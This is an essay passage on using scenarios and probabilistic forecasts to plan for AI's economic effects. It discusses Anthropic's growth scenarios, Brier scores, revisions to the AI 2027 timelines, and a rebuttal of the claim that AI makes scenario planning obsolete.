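Anthropic gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so nobody could say whether they had done well if the US economy grew by 4 percent in 2030. That rate is between its modest scenario, at 2.4 percent, and its substantial one, at 5.4 percent. Leaving out probabilities also encourages readers to treat the middle scenario as the forecast. Shell eventually wrote only two scenarios to avoid this, but the response to AI 2027 shows that readers can treat even one fast scenario as a prediction of the average case.

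Attaching probabilities addresses both problems. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 will score 0.01 if it doesn't arrive and 0.81 if it does. In an analysis that Convergence Analysis cites, the forecasting site Metaculus scored 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent.

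A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so planners also need predictions they can check sooner. Korinek gave each of his three scenarios a probability above 10 percent, which leaves too wide a range to score precisely. AI 2027 contained many small predictions with dates, so its authors could compare it with reality within a year.

AI may make it cheaper to attach probabilities to scenarios. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A team of human superforecasters could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. But scenario planners mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how high unemployment would rise if diffusion reached 60 percent. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because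 the condition may never be met.

Planners can also revise their scenarios as evidence arrives. The AI Futures Project now updates its dates every few months and has moved them in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 was published and later moved to about 2030. In April 2026, his median for the automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the whole team expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

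Revising this often keeps a forecast current, but a ministry can't start and cancel a two-year project every time the date changes. It could act only when a revision changes the best decision. In the earlier example, raising the extreme scenario's probability from 1 to 3 percent wouldn't change the decision, but raising it from 3 to 7 percent would justify building the payment system.

A sponsor can still influence which futures planners consider, even if they revise their scenarios more often. The best protection is to let people with other interests change the assumptions or write their own scenarios. Anthropic has put its model online, although visitors can change only the inputs it already contains. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a good alternative to AI 2027. Some people responded to the story with their own forecasts, including the sceptic Lunt in *My AI Predictions for 2027*,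 but Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared. The reward was small for work that had taken the original team more than a year, so governments that want rival scenarios may have to pay for them.

An influential scenario can also work against its author's intentions. The AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow down, but Marcus argues that vivid stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and make the American and Chinese governments more eager to race. Publishing the model and inviting rival scenarios don't prevent this, because the effect comes from how readers use the story.

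### Whether AI changes too fast for scenarios

Some people would give up the method altogether. In *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (IMD, 2023), the management professor Stefan Michel argues that scenario planning works best with one main uncertainty, such as the price of oil, and that AI has too many. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from robotics to quantum computing, and says they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. He concludes that organisations should learn by using AI instead, because nobody can follow every combination and exponential progress makes forecasts impossible.

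The number came from ChatGPT and is slightly wrong. Twenty-four technologies have 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible combinations, including the one that contains none of them. More importantly, planners don't need to examine every combination. An insurer cares how AI affects employment, and thousands of different combinations might lead to the same number of jobs. Planners can group futures by what they mean for the decision, as the Centre for Future Generations did.

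Scenario planning can handle more than one uncertainty, and even Shell's first scenarios varied several things at once. Exponential progress can also be forecast, since a quantity that doubles every year is easy to predict while it keeps doubling. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because they allowed for a fast trend slowing down. Predicting when such a trend will end is much harder, which is a reason to have one scenario in which it continues and another in which it stops.

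A better argument for Michel's conclusion is that scenarios about AI go out of date quickly. AI 2027 took so long to write that its lead author's median forecast had moved by a year before it was published. A ministry that spent two years on a set of scenarios could finish with descriptions of AI systems that had already been replaced. But how quickly a scenario ages depends on what it describes. A list of the best models may be out of date in a few months, while the question of how to fund public services if wages collapse will stay relevant for much longer.

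Learning by using AI is good advice for a publisher that can try a new tool in one department and stop if it goes wrong. A finance ministry can also learn this way whether AI processes tax returns accurately. But it can't run a small trial of losing most of its wage taxes, and by the time it could learn from experience, it would already need another source of revenue.
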